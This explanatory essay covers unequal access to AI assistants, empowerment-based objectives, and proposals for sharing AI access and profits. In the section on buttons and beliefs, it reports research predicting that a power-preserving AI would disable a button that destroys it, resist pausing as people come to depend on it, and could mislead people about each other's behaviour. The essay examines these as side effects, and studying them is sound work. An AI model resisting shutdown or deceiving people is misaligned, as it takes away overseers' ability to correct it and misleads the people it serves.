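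The same distinction can help policymakers decide where to limit AI. A ban on AI tutors would take away what students learn from them, as well as any advantage students gain over each other. Limiting how many agents one company may send to a public consultation would take away much less, since the five-hundredth agent mainly makes it harder for other people to be heard. Sharp and colleagues warn that caps on agents' power could hold back innovation, which is another reason to limit particular uses instead of the agents themselves.

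### Spreading the gains faster

Allen Buchanan thinks unequal access to enhancements is usually a reason to spread them faster, not to ban them. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he compares biomedical enhancements with older ones such as literacy and computers, which also gave their first users an advantage. Keeping everyone at the same level because one group would benefit first is a little like closing the schools until there is a place for every child. Buchanan also argues that many enhancements become more useful to each person as others get them. He adds that governments have an interest in subsidising enhancements that make people more productive, as they do with education.

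Allen Buchanan, Tony Cole and Robert Keohane proposed an international institute to speed up the spread of useful inventions. It would offer prizes and other rewards to companies that widened access. As a last resort, it could license an invention to other producers without the owner's consent, while compensating the owner.

How well this works depends on how fast the south catches up. If the gap at (40, 11) halves every two years, it falls from 29 to less than 4 in six years. If it halves every ten years, it is still about 19 after six, which gives the north plenty of time to write rules that protect its lead. The gap may also keep reopening. If the capability of the best agents doubled every year and the south always got them two years late, southerners would become more capable every year, but their agents would always be a quarter as capable as the north's. Spreading a capability quickly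 is the wrong remedy, however, if each new user could cause a disaster with it.

Others have proposed making access a right. The idea is often traced to *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017), but the rights called for in that paper concerned privacy, identity and agency. Yuste, Goering and their colleagues expected that pressure to adopt devices that extend people's mental capacities would raise issues of equitable access, and they feared an arms race between countries that augment their soldiers and analysts. They recommended national and international guidelines to limit which augmenting devices people may use and in what contexts, with strict regulation of military uses, though they warned that outright bans could push a technology underground.

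The right to fair access to mental augmentation appeared later, in the list of five "neurorights" promoted by the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded. Lawmakers have mostly taken up other items on that list. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator. In 2024, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data, but like the Chilean measures, these laws don't entitle anyone to augmentation.

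Companies can respect a right to privacy mostly by leaving people's data alone, but a right to access requires somebody to pay for it and decide how much is fair. If a southerner sued for access, the judge would have to decide whether she was entitled to 10, 12 or as much as the north has.

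## Assistants that count their effect on other people

A right to an AI assistant would not protect anyone from other people's assistants. A hospital robot might help a nurse by clearing boxes out of her way but leave them in front of a patient's door. The nurse meant no harm, but nobody told the robot to consider patients, so the patient loses the use of the door. Researchers have begun to measure such losses and to design AI systems that account for them.

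### Influence in bits

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the usual measure in 2005. They called it empowerment, here "measured empowerment" to keep it apart from the everyday word. It is the information, in bits, that a person's actions carry about the later state of the world. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it as the largest possible value of

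I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where A is what the person does over some number of steps and S is the state of the world afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about that state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. The difference, called mutual information, is largest for some particular way of choosing among the available actions.

Suppose Ella is in a lift with four buttons that lead to different floors, and she is equally likely to press any of them. Four equally likely destinations amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of it, so her actions carry 2 bits of information about where she ends up. If an assistant that serves somebody else reprograms the lift so that two buttons lead to the ground floor and two to the first, only two equally likely destinations are left, and her actions carry 1 bit. If the lift ignored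 the buttons and went to a random floor, she might still see all four floors, but her actions would carry 0 bits because they would not affect where she went.

The measure leaves out what people want and what they are entitled to. If Ella only goes to the first floor, she may not miss the bit of empowerment she lost. A lock on a front door reduces a burglar's measured empowerment, and few people would call that a wrong. So a fall in bits shows that someone has less influence over what happens, but not whether they had a claim to that influence.

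### Helping without guessing

Measured empowerment appealed to designers because an assistant could increase it without knowing what its user wanted. Du and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid where blocks that only the assistant could move trapped a simulated person. In one test, the person began in the centre. An assistant that inferred the person's goal from their movements always succeeded when it had only two candidate goals and one was correct. When the true goal was not among its candidates, it succeeded only 55% of the time, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. An assistant that maximised measured empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with accurate goal inference.

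Du and colleagues then had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with an AI copilot. People landed it successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training rewarded a rough substitute for empowerment, and 17% when it didn't. If the reward was too large, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering and prevented people from landing. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applied the idea to language models, and participants in an 18-person study preferred its assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. These experiments all paired one person with one assistant, so nobody else could interfere or lose out.

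### Adding a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a simulated bystander whom the assistant does not serve. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching their own goal, and neither reward reduces the other. In one early test, the assistant blocked a hallway with a box and cut off the bystander, whichever of four similar measures of the user's options the researchers trained it to increase.

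The current version of the study uses 100 random layouts of walls and boxes on 5×5 grids for each of four levels of assistant capability. Yang and colleagues trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's measured empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and act on it. They count a bystander as disempowered if her measured empowerment, averaged over a run, is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant. The table gives the share of layouts where this happened.

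| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's inferred goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, with no body in the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so chance could explain the differences between the columns in the first two rows but is very unlikely to explain those in the last two.

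A more capable assistant sometimes did less harm. With the empowerment objective, disempowerment fell from 56% to 31% of layouts when the assistant had no body and could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that it then had more ways to help the user and was less likely to hurt the bystander. Without a body, it also could not block anyone's path. In one push-only layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run while she kept trying to reach it.

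Letting the assistant freeze the bystander for three steps raised disempowerment from 58% to 96% of layouts when the assistant pursued the user's goal. With the empowerment objective, disempowerment went from 31% to 27%, a change well within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues think this is because of how each assistant treats the bystander's movements. For the assistant pursuing the user's goal, a bystander who wanders near the user is interference, and freezing her removes it. The empowerment assistant scores each situation by simulating the user's next steps alongside a bystander who moves at random, so it already accounts for her movements and has less reason to stop them.

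This explanation is a hypothesis and seems incomplete. A bystander who may randomly step into the user's path also makes the results of the user's actions less predictable. This lowers the user's score and gives the assistant some reason to freeze the bystander. Researchers could test the explanation by simulating a bystander who heads for her own goal and checking whether the empowerment assistant freezes her more often.

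The percentages apply only to these grids and can't be used to estimate how often a hospital robot would harm patients. The program that generates the layouts starts the user beside boxes that can trap them and tries to keep the other boxes off the bystander's path. The assistant therefore has a lot of room to help the user and to harm the bystander.

### Compared with a random assistant

These results also depend on the baseline, like any claim that one person's gain leaves another worse off. Yang and colleagues use an assistant that acts at random to represent no assistance. But this assistant still moves boxes, sometimes opens a path by accident, and occasionally freezes the bystander if it has that ability.

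In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner. The trained assistant leaves her there because the user never needs to go to that corner. If she has 0 bits while trapped and 2 when free, and would be free for half the run with a random assistant, she averages 1 bit with the random assistant and 0 with the trained one, so she counts as disempowered. But she is no worse off than she would be with an assistant that stands still. She may reasonably complain that the trained assistant could have freed her, but that is different from complaining that it blocked her door.

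The random baseline can also hide harm. A random assistant that sometimes freezes the bystander sets a lower standard for the trained assistant, so the 27% may be too low. Also comparing the trained assistant with one that does nothing would help separate harm from failure to help.

Yang and colleagues' estimate of empowerment is narrower than the definition. Their program tries each of a person's possible first actions, moves everyone at random for the rest of a three-step window, and records only where that person ends up. In a corridor where Ella can step left or right, choosing all three steps lets her reach any of four places, which gives her 2 bits of empowerment. She gets about 0.31 bits if she chooses only the first step and the other two are random. The estimate may also miss a box that blocks a goal more than three steps away. Yang and colleagues also report rewards, which show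 more directly whether people reach their goals.

A theorem in the study gives conditions under which a bystander must lose empowerment. Here, a trade-off action is one that raises the user's expected future empowerment by at least some fixed amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Suppose the trained assistant takes η more of these actions than the reference assistant, and everything else it does differently raises the bystander's empowerment by at most ε in total. The bystander then loses at least ηδ − ε. For example, if 20 extra trade-off actions each lower her empowerment by 0.1 bits and the other differences raise it by at most 1.5 bits, she loses at least 0.5 bits.

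The theorem assumes most of what it concludes. ε has to cover every other effect of the assistant, including any accidental benefit to the bystander, and the theorem gives no way to find ε in advance. If the bystander in the example might get back 3 bits, we can no longer tell from the theorem whether she loses. Adding up the losses from separate actions can also count the same loss twice, because each one covers the bystander's whole future. If an assistant blocks a door and then keeps it blocked, the losses from the two actions partly overlap. The theorem is useful for setting out the problem, but the evidence that assistants harm bystanders comes from the simulations.

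### Serving the user and the bystander

An assistant can avoid some of this harm by maximising a joint objective, such as the sum of the user's and the bystander's measured empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Switching to the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%.

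Bystanders also earned more reward on average with the joint objective, while users earned significantly less. In one layout that Yang and colleagues describe in detail, both the user and the bystander still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the assistant's benefit.

People may not want to pay for an assistant that slows them down for the sake of strangers, but other people's assistants affect them too. Suppose ten neighbours each have an assistant that gives its owner 3 bits and takes 0.5 bits from each of the other nine. Each neighbour gains 3 bits and loses 4.5, so everyone ends up 1.5 bits worse off. If each assistant instead gave its owner 1 bit and harmed nobody, everyone would end up 1 bit better off. But any one neighbour could then gain another 2 bits by switching back to the harmful kind, so getting people to use the harmless kind may require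 a rule that covers everyone's assistants.

A joint objective also needs weights. Yang and colleagues weight the user and the bystander equally, and point out that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The assistant has to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a busy corridor. A simple sum also lets a big enough gain for the user outweigh any loss to the bystander, even the loss of her last remaining choice.

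### Influence that nobody needs

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that an assistant can maximise someone's measured empowerment while making all of their goals unreachable. We should therefore ask whether more bits of empowerment benefit a person before deciding how to add up bits across people.

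In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can either make the goals reachable or give the person a board with seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step, the person can flip one switch or none, which gives eight possible results, or 3 bits. Over three steps, that adds up to 9 bits. If the assistant makes the goals reachable instead, the person can produce only 13 different sequences of events, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises measured empowerment would therefore provide the switches and leave every goal unreachable.

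The result of an action can also be predictable but not what the person wanted. If each button in Ella's lift always takes her to a different floor from the one on its label, her actions still carry 2 bits of information, but she won't reach the floor she wants until she works out the pattern. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe two versions of an interface that are equally informative about which of two goals someone was pursuing, but people attain their goal 90% of the time with one version and never with the other.

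Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that if someone can reliably attain any one of many mutually exclusive goals, their measured empowerment must be high. High measured empowerment does not guarantee anything about the goals someone can attain. They do not claim that any of the measures they study would be a safe objective for an AI system by itself.

They suggest monitoring how much power users of a deployed system keep by comparing how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. For instance, if there are four possible goals and people achieve theirs 90% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, the results must carry at least 1.4 bits of information about which goal people had. This requires records of what people were trying to do. A company may have such records for its users, but to collect them for bystanders it would have to monitor people who never chose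 to use its product.

### From one person's goals to everyone's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, builds its measure from a person's capability C to attain each goal. If the goal is already attained, C is 1. If not, C is the average capability they will have at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.9, C is 0.81 for a goal they are certain to reach in two steps and 0 for one they can never reach. The AI needs a model of how people pursue goals, including the mistakes they make, but it doesn't need to know which goal anyone has.

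An individual's power I combines the capabilities for all the goals they might have:

I = log<sub>2</sub> Σ C<sup>ζ</sup>

Heitzig and Potham derive this from a list of conditions. The measure must depend only on how attainable the goals are. Adding an unreachable goal must change nothing, and a comparison between two situations must not depend on a goal that is equally attainable in both. These conditions lead to a sum over goals of some function of C. If delaying every goal equally must never change which situation gives someone more power, that function has to be C raised to an exponent ζ. They set ζ above 1 so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, the value they favour, two goals that someone can attain for certain give 1 bit, while four goals with a capability of one half each give 0 bits.

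The logarithm comes from the last condition, which concerns unrelated parts of life. If someone can choose among 4 goals at work and 8 at home, they have 32 combinations. A logarithm turns that product into a sum, so 2 bits at work and 3 at home add up to 5.

The power of the whole population, P, is

P = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ 2<sup>−ξI</sup>

where the sum is over people. Each person adds a penalty that shrinks as their power grows. Heitzig and Potham want the worst-off to matter most, so they require that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, which means that the penalty must fall towards zero. Delaying everybody's goals equally takes the same number of bits from each person, and must not change how the AI ranks two situations. Together with the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from the more powerful to the less powerful, this leaves only the exponential form. ξ,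 the inequality parameter, sets how steeply the penalty falls. If it is 1, someone with 0 bits adds a penalty of 1, someone with 1 bit adds ½ and someone with 2 bits adds ¼.

The formula can lead to a different choice than a simple sum would. Suppose a user and a bystander have 1 bit each. An assistant can take a shortcut that raises the user to 4 bits and lowers the bystander to 0, or a slower route that raises the user to 2 and leaves the bystander at 1.

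| Action | User's bits | Bystander's bits | Sum of bits | P, if ξ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Short cut | 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.09 |
| Slower route | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.42 |

An assistant that serves only the user takes the short cut, and so does one that maximises the sum. An assistant that maximises P takes the slower route, and it ranks doing nothing above the short cut.

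No gain to the user could make up for the bystander losing her only bit. When both people have 1 bit, their penalties add up to ½ + ½ = 1. Once she has 0 bits, her penalty alone is 1, and the user's penalty is always above zero, so the total is more than 1. But gains to two people can outweigh one person's loss. Three people with 1 bit each have a total penalty of 1.5. If one falls to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the total drops to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. If the other two rise to only 2 bits each, the total stays at 1.5, so any rise beyond that is enough.

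### One person against a crowd

In general, if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to k other people can make up for one person's fall to 0 as long as

k ≤ 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1

For any larger k, some gain to the others can make up for that person's loss, and in a large population the gain each of them needs can be tiny. With ξ = 1 and a thousand gainers, each needs to rise only from 1 bit to about 1.0014 bits. So an assistant could take away one person's last choice to give a thousand others an improvement that none of them would notice.

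Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and connect it with minimal individual rights. But at any fixed value of ξ, the protection weakens as the population grows, whereas rights usually don't. To protect one person against any gain to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20. A small gain, a fraction of a bit, for someone with 1 bit would then count about a million times as much as the same gain for someone with 2 bits. The AI would attend almost only to the worst off, much as Rawls's rule requires.

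A limit on the AI's actions might protect individuals better than a larger ξ. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could help its own user as long as its actions are not expected to reduce aggregate power in the long run. This would suit personal assistants, but because the limit applies to the aggregate, a thousand small gains could still offset one person's loss. A separate minimum for each person would prevent that. But sometimes every available action takes somebody below the minimum, as when closing a fire door traps one person and leaving it open endangers ten.

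Much also depends on the list of goals. If it contains ten colours of car and one entry for good health, a sick person who can have any of the cars gets log<sub>2</sub> 10, or 3.3 bits, while a healthy person who can't afford a car gets 0. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variants than others, which can lead to mistakes and manipulation. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But someone still has to decide how finely the AI's model divides the world into states, and a model that distinguishes ten colours of car but only one state of health would have the same problem.

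### Buttons, beliefs and the AI's own power

Heitzig and Potham expect their objective to produce some desirable behavior. In one of their examples, if people press the wrong button 10% of the time and their discount factor is 0.99, the AI would ask for confirmation once before it acts. But they also expect the AI to protect itself. For most parameter values, it would disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently end the help it gives. It would leave a pause button working unless people were too likely to press either button or relied on it too heavily.

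The proof seems to contain a slip that makes the AI look more willing to be paused than it would be. The proof raises a person's number of bits to a power, whereas the paper's formulas raise 2 to a multiple of that number. In the proof's version, an AI that adds 10 bits to someone's power leaves the pause button working if the chance of a pause at each step is below roughly one in ten. With the exponential restored, the limit for a patient AI with ξ and the matching parameter for inequality over time both set to 1 is 1/(2<sup>10</sup> − 1), or about one in a thousand. For an AI that adds 3 bits, the limit falls from one in three to one in seven. Such an AI would be less willing to let people stop it the more they depended on it.

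The AI might also mislead people about each other. Suppose that during a drought each household saves water only if it believes most others do. If only half are saving, the AI could tell everyone that nearly all are. More households would then save, the reservoir would last longer, and people could attain more of their goals. Aggregate power would increase because people had false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI when people's beliefs about others differ from its own model, which would give it a reason to share what it knows.

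The AI's own power could grow faster than anyone else's. Even if it reports all its research findings, some may be useful only to the AI because no human can understand them. The objective counts only human power, so the AI has no direct reason to limit this gap. Heitzig and Potham think it debatable whether the gap matters if people also gain power. It matters for non-domination, because people's new options may last only as long as the AI keeps providing them.

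An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), reported an experiment in a simulated grid and listed much the same side effects. The 2026 version is theoretical. Both versions call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing people's dependence on the AI by making it assume that it may break down, or even turn against people. For example, suppose the AI can offer two kinds of help, with ξ = 1. The first raises a person from 2 bits to 5 but leaves them with 0 if the AI fails, because they have forgotten how to manage alone. The second raises them to 4 and leaves them with 2 if it fails. An AI that never expects to fail chooses the first. If it assumes a 10% chance of failure, the expected penalty is about 0.13 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so it chooses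 the second and the person can still manage without it.

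## Institutions for sharing access and income

An assistant that considers bystanders can leave their options open, but it won't give them an assistant of their own or replace a lost wage, both of which require funding. Some proposals would share access to AI, and others would share the money it makes. Several access schemes are already running, while most of the large income schemes are still pledges, bills or academic papers.

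### Public computers

Public computing programmes help researchers and small organisations that can't afford the hardware their larger rivals own. Taxpayers pay most of the cost, and applicants compete for time on the machines. In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, using computing time and other resources from federal agencies and companies. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) offers similar access.

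These programmes make more research possible, but they don't give anyone as much computing power as the largest companies have. Suppose 200 teams share a public cluster of 10,000 chips equally, while one company trains its models on 500,000. Each team gets 50 chips, a ten-thousandth of what the company uses. That may be enough to adapt a medical model or check some of the company's claims about safety, but not to build a model that rivals the company's.

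*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that public facilities favour uses in the public interest, publish their criteria and submit to independent review. It also recommends that users be able to move their work elsewhere, because a public facility could otherwise make them dependent on one supplier.

Public money can also produce private property. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI scientists trained on public research papers and biobanks may turn that shared knowledge into patents. It suggests contracts that automatically send part of the royalties from a discovery to the public computing facility that made it possible. If a drug earned $200 million in royalties and the public share was 5%, the facility would get $10 million. Patients might still be unable to afford the drug, so the paper also proposes requiring affordable prices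 for technologies of public interest.

### Subscriptions and downloadable models

A government can instead buy people access to a finished product. Estonia's AI Leap programme began doing this in September 2025 for about 20,000 upper-secondary students and their teachers, with money from the state and private companies. It addresses the disadvantage a student faces when classmates have better tools at home.

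Buying everyone a subscription can be wasteful. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, so buying one for each of 10 million adults would cost $2.4 billion a year at full price. If only 30% of them used it, the government would pay $800 a year for each user. It could negotiate to pay only for people who use the service, but it would still depend on a supplier that can raise the price when the contract ends.

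Open-weight models avoid this dependence, and their developers bear the cost of training. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) describes two ways these models spread profits. Users keep more of what they earn because they don't pay the developer for access, and independent developers can build products that compete with those of large companies. The paper also predicts that a lack of money and computing power will limit this competition. Sharp and colleagues likewise argue that once the model is free, hardware and engineering skill become the bottleneck. People without either can pay a company to run an open model for them, and competition between these companies should keep the price down.

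Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. If capability doubled every year, as in the earlier two-region example, a three-month lag would leave users of open models with 84% of the best capability. That gap would hardly matter for filling in a form, but it could matter in a negotiation. The lag may also grow, because developers choose whether to release the weights of their next model and have good reason to withhold them if the model could help attackers.

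### Why the same tool gives unequal results

In Peru, the One Laptop per Child programme supplied cheap laptops to rural primary schools, raising the number of computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18, but a randomised evaluation found no improvement in mathematics or language scores. An AI tutor can do much more than a laptop, but the Kenyan entrepreneurs and the Turkish students show that people can also do worse with AI than without it.

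Some people lack the money to act on AI advice. Suppose an AI adviser tells two farmers about a seed that costs $200 and would add $500 to each farmer's harvest. The first buys it and gains $300, but the second has no savings and cannot buy it. A small loan would help the second farmer more than a better AI model.

A lack of skills may become less of a barrier to access. Sharp and colleagues note that ChatGPT has spread rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because its interface accepts ordinary language. They also describe public AI agents that could fill in forms and look for benefits people are entitled to. These agents seem to be one of the best uses of public money, because they would most help people who now struggle with forms.

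Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) reviews research on existing job programmes. Traditional government retraining has had mixed results, while shorter courses connected to particular employers have raised participants' incomes significantly. Systems that recommend jobs have had modest effects. For people who need new skills, a subscription that comes with a course and an employer looking for staff is therefore more likely to raise incomes than a subscription alone.

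The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* says AI could be an equaliser for people who lack legal, financial or medical advice, but only if the tools are accessible and their users help design them. The foundation plans to fund pilots. A useful pilot would give some people the tool alone and others the tool with training or a small grant, then compare their incomes a year later.

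### Sharing between countries

Countries can share models, computing power or money. The main overview is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues. Sharing could persuade countries without advanced AI to join a safety agreement, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Dennis and colleagues suggest that it may also appeal to leading countries that want a larger share of the world market. This commercial motive makes sharing more likely but also more one-sided, because the countries that receive help may become long-term customers.

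*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative to share models. With funding from member states and development programmes, the Collaborative would buy or develop AI systems and adapt them with local businesses and governments. The paper compares it to Gavi, which promotes vaccination. Unlike a vaccine, which keeps working after the programme ends, a hosted AI model needs electricity, an internet connection and a supplier that keeps it running.

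*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would share the cost of a large computing cluster. If each country got time on the cluster in proportion to what it paid, one that could afford only 0.1% of the cost would get 0.1% of the time. Dividing time by population or need would help poor countries more but might deter rich ones from joining.

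Money is the most flexible thing to share, because people can spend it on whatever they lack. One argument for sharing it is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should get some of the benefit. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that many international agreements resemble deals, and that the Nagoya Protocol, for example, can crudely be seen as payment for genetic resources. On that model, countries that supply AI companies with data, minerals or workers could also ask for payment.

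*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that countries other than the one where an AI company is headquartered can have a legitimate claim on its profits. It lists withholding tax at the source as one remedy. If customers in Ghana paid an American company $100 million a year, a 10% tax would let Ghana keep $10 million before the money left the country. The company might raise its prices there in response. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova instead proposes a global dividend system, which would not require each country to tax the companies itself.

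By late 2026, governments had mainly funded computing for their own countries or regions, including the American, European and Japanese facilities. In July, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* still called for development banks and donors to help pay for computing in poorer countries. The Frontier AI Collaborative and the global dividend remain proposals.

### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a way to share profits between countries without waiting for a treaty. An AI company would promise to give away part of any profits so large that only an economic transformation could produce them. The promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, so companies should be more willing to make it early. The amount given away would depend on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces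 in a year.

| Part of the profit, as a share of world product | Portion the company gives away |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

These are marginal rates, like those of an income tax, so each applies only to the profit within its band. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume a world product of $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company gives nothing from its first $268 billion. It gives 1% of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of the profit. Divided among 10 billion people, that is about $49 each.

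They also estimate that the promise would cost $649 million for a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of making such profits every year from 2060 onwards. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. They take 10% off the value of a payment for each year of delay. The usual way to apply a 10% discount rate is to divide by 1.1 for each year, which gives about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times the largest donor's cash gifts. The promise would still be cheap relative to the profits, but it would cost more than they estimate.

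The clause could miss large gains if many companies share them. If ten companies in the example each made a profit equal to 0.1% of world product, they would earn $2.68 trillion together and owe nothing. One company earning that total would owe $24 billion. A signatory might therefore split itself up or report its profits elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that careful drafting can solve only part of this problem.

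The obvious alternative is to tax the profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall. But a clause needs only a company's agreement, not a political majority, and it can send money abroad. Who receives the money would depend on who distributes it, though, and the proposal leaves the choice of distributor open.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that the choice of which causes receive windfall donations also affects safety. In its model of companies racing to develop AI, scaling down everyone's profits does not by itself change how they compete. Their behavior depends on how much the losers dislike the causes that the winner donates to. If companies approve of those causes, they mind losing less and have less reason to take risks to win.

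### Taxes, shares and slices of computing power

Governments rely heavily on taxing wages, which becomes a problem if AI moves income from workers to owners. According to Anthropic's framework, taxes on labour are substantially higher than taxes on capital. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and pay 30% in tax, while owners get 40 and pay 15%. The government collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners, for a total of 24. If AI raises output to 120 but workers get only 40 and owners get 80, the government collects 12 from each group. Its revenue is still 24, and it has more unemployed people to support.

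Taxing capital at 30% would raise the total to 36. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a basic income financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes. In 2026, OpenAI also proposed higher capital gains taxes for top earners and a tax on corporate AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Companies can avoid such taxes by reporting profits in another country. One remedy, from a collection of ideas published by Anthropic, is to allocate business taxes by where customers are located.

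A levy on AI use, for example on the amount of text a model processes, is harder to avoid by moving profits. But it taxes a student's AI tutor at the same rate as an agent that replaces a clerk. It also makes AI more expensive to use, so part of the revenue might have to go back to users who could no longer afford it.

The public could instead own shares in AI companies. On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make large American AI companies hand over half of their stock to a public fund. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* puts the threshold for inclusion at $200 million in annual revenue. Existing shareholders would pay, and everyone in America would receive a dividend. His office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, values the fund at $7 trillion. A 5% payout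 would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

The payout conflicts with the bill's other aim, public control through voting shares. Shares produce cash only if the companies pay dividends or the fund sells them. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to 30% in ten years. Keeping all the shares would preserve the votes but could leave people with little income for years.

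Ownership also gives the public a reason to tolerate harm. If a safety rule lowered the companies' value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's dividend would fall by about $100. The New Republic makes a similar point about data centres and lost jobs. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that AI companies may welcome a public stake as insurance against regulation and trouble making a profit.

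Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested another approach in a 2024 podcast interview. Everyone would get a share of the computing power of a future AI model, which they could use, sell for income or donate. If each person got a fixed amount, it would soon become a smaller share of the world's computing power as the total grew. A fixed percentage would keep pace, but each person's share would be tiny, and the owners of the data centres would still decide what runs on them.

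### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. The dividend is the best-known evidence on how people respond to such payments. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with that in similar states and found that the dividend had no effect on total employment but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. One likely explanation is that some people worked less, while residents' extra spending created jobs for others.

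This is reassuring about small payments, but it is weak evidence about a dividend that has to replace wages. Alaskans got $1,000 each in 2025, too little to live on for a year, and nearly all of them could still look for work. If most people had lost their jobs to AI, extra spending might create work for machines rather than people.

Alaska also shows how hard it is to live off a fund. Its fund holds over $89 billion, or roughly $120,000 for each resident. The fund in Sanders's bill would hold about $20,600 for each American, yet it is supposed to pay the same dividend. Alaska pays out under 1% of its fund in dividends because it also uses the fund's earnings to run the state. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature could decide each year how much to pay, so people who had planned around the old formula had no legal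 claim to the rest.

### Promises and laws

The American government already puts $1,000 in an investment account for each child born between 2025 and 2028, under a programme called Trump Accounts. The accounts can hold only index funds, which own small pieces of many companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes allowing shares in AI companies too, and extending the accounts to adults, starting with those entering the workforce and those in occupations exposed to AI.

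Other proposals followed in 2026. Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* reports that President Trump spoke in June of giving the public pieces of AI companies, and that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for this. In August the British MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026).

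In October, Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that shareholders would first have to approve the fund. The board could add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rose by 50% above a baseline the company had not yet announced. The next day, Elon Musk promised to give every child in America one SpaceX share in 2027.

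| Measure | Who pays | Who receives | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump Accounts | Federal government | American children born 2025–2028 | Law |
| Sanders's fund | Shareholders of large AI companies | Everyone in America | Bill |
| Trump's public stakes | AI companies | American public | Idea, with no legal mechanism in June |
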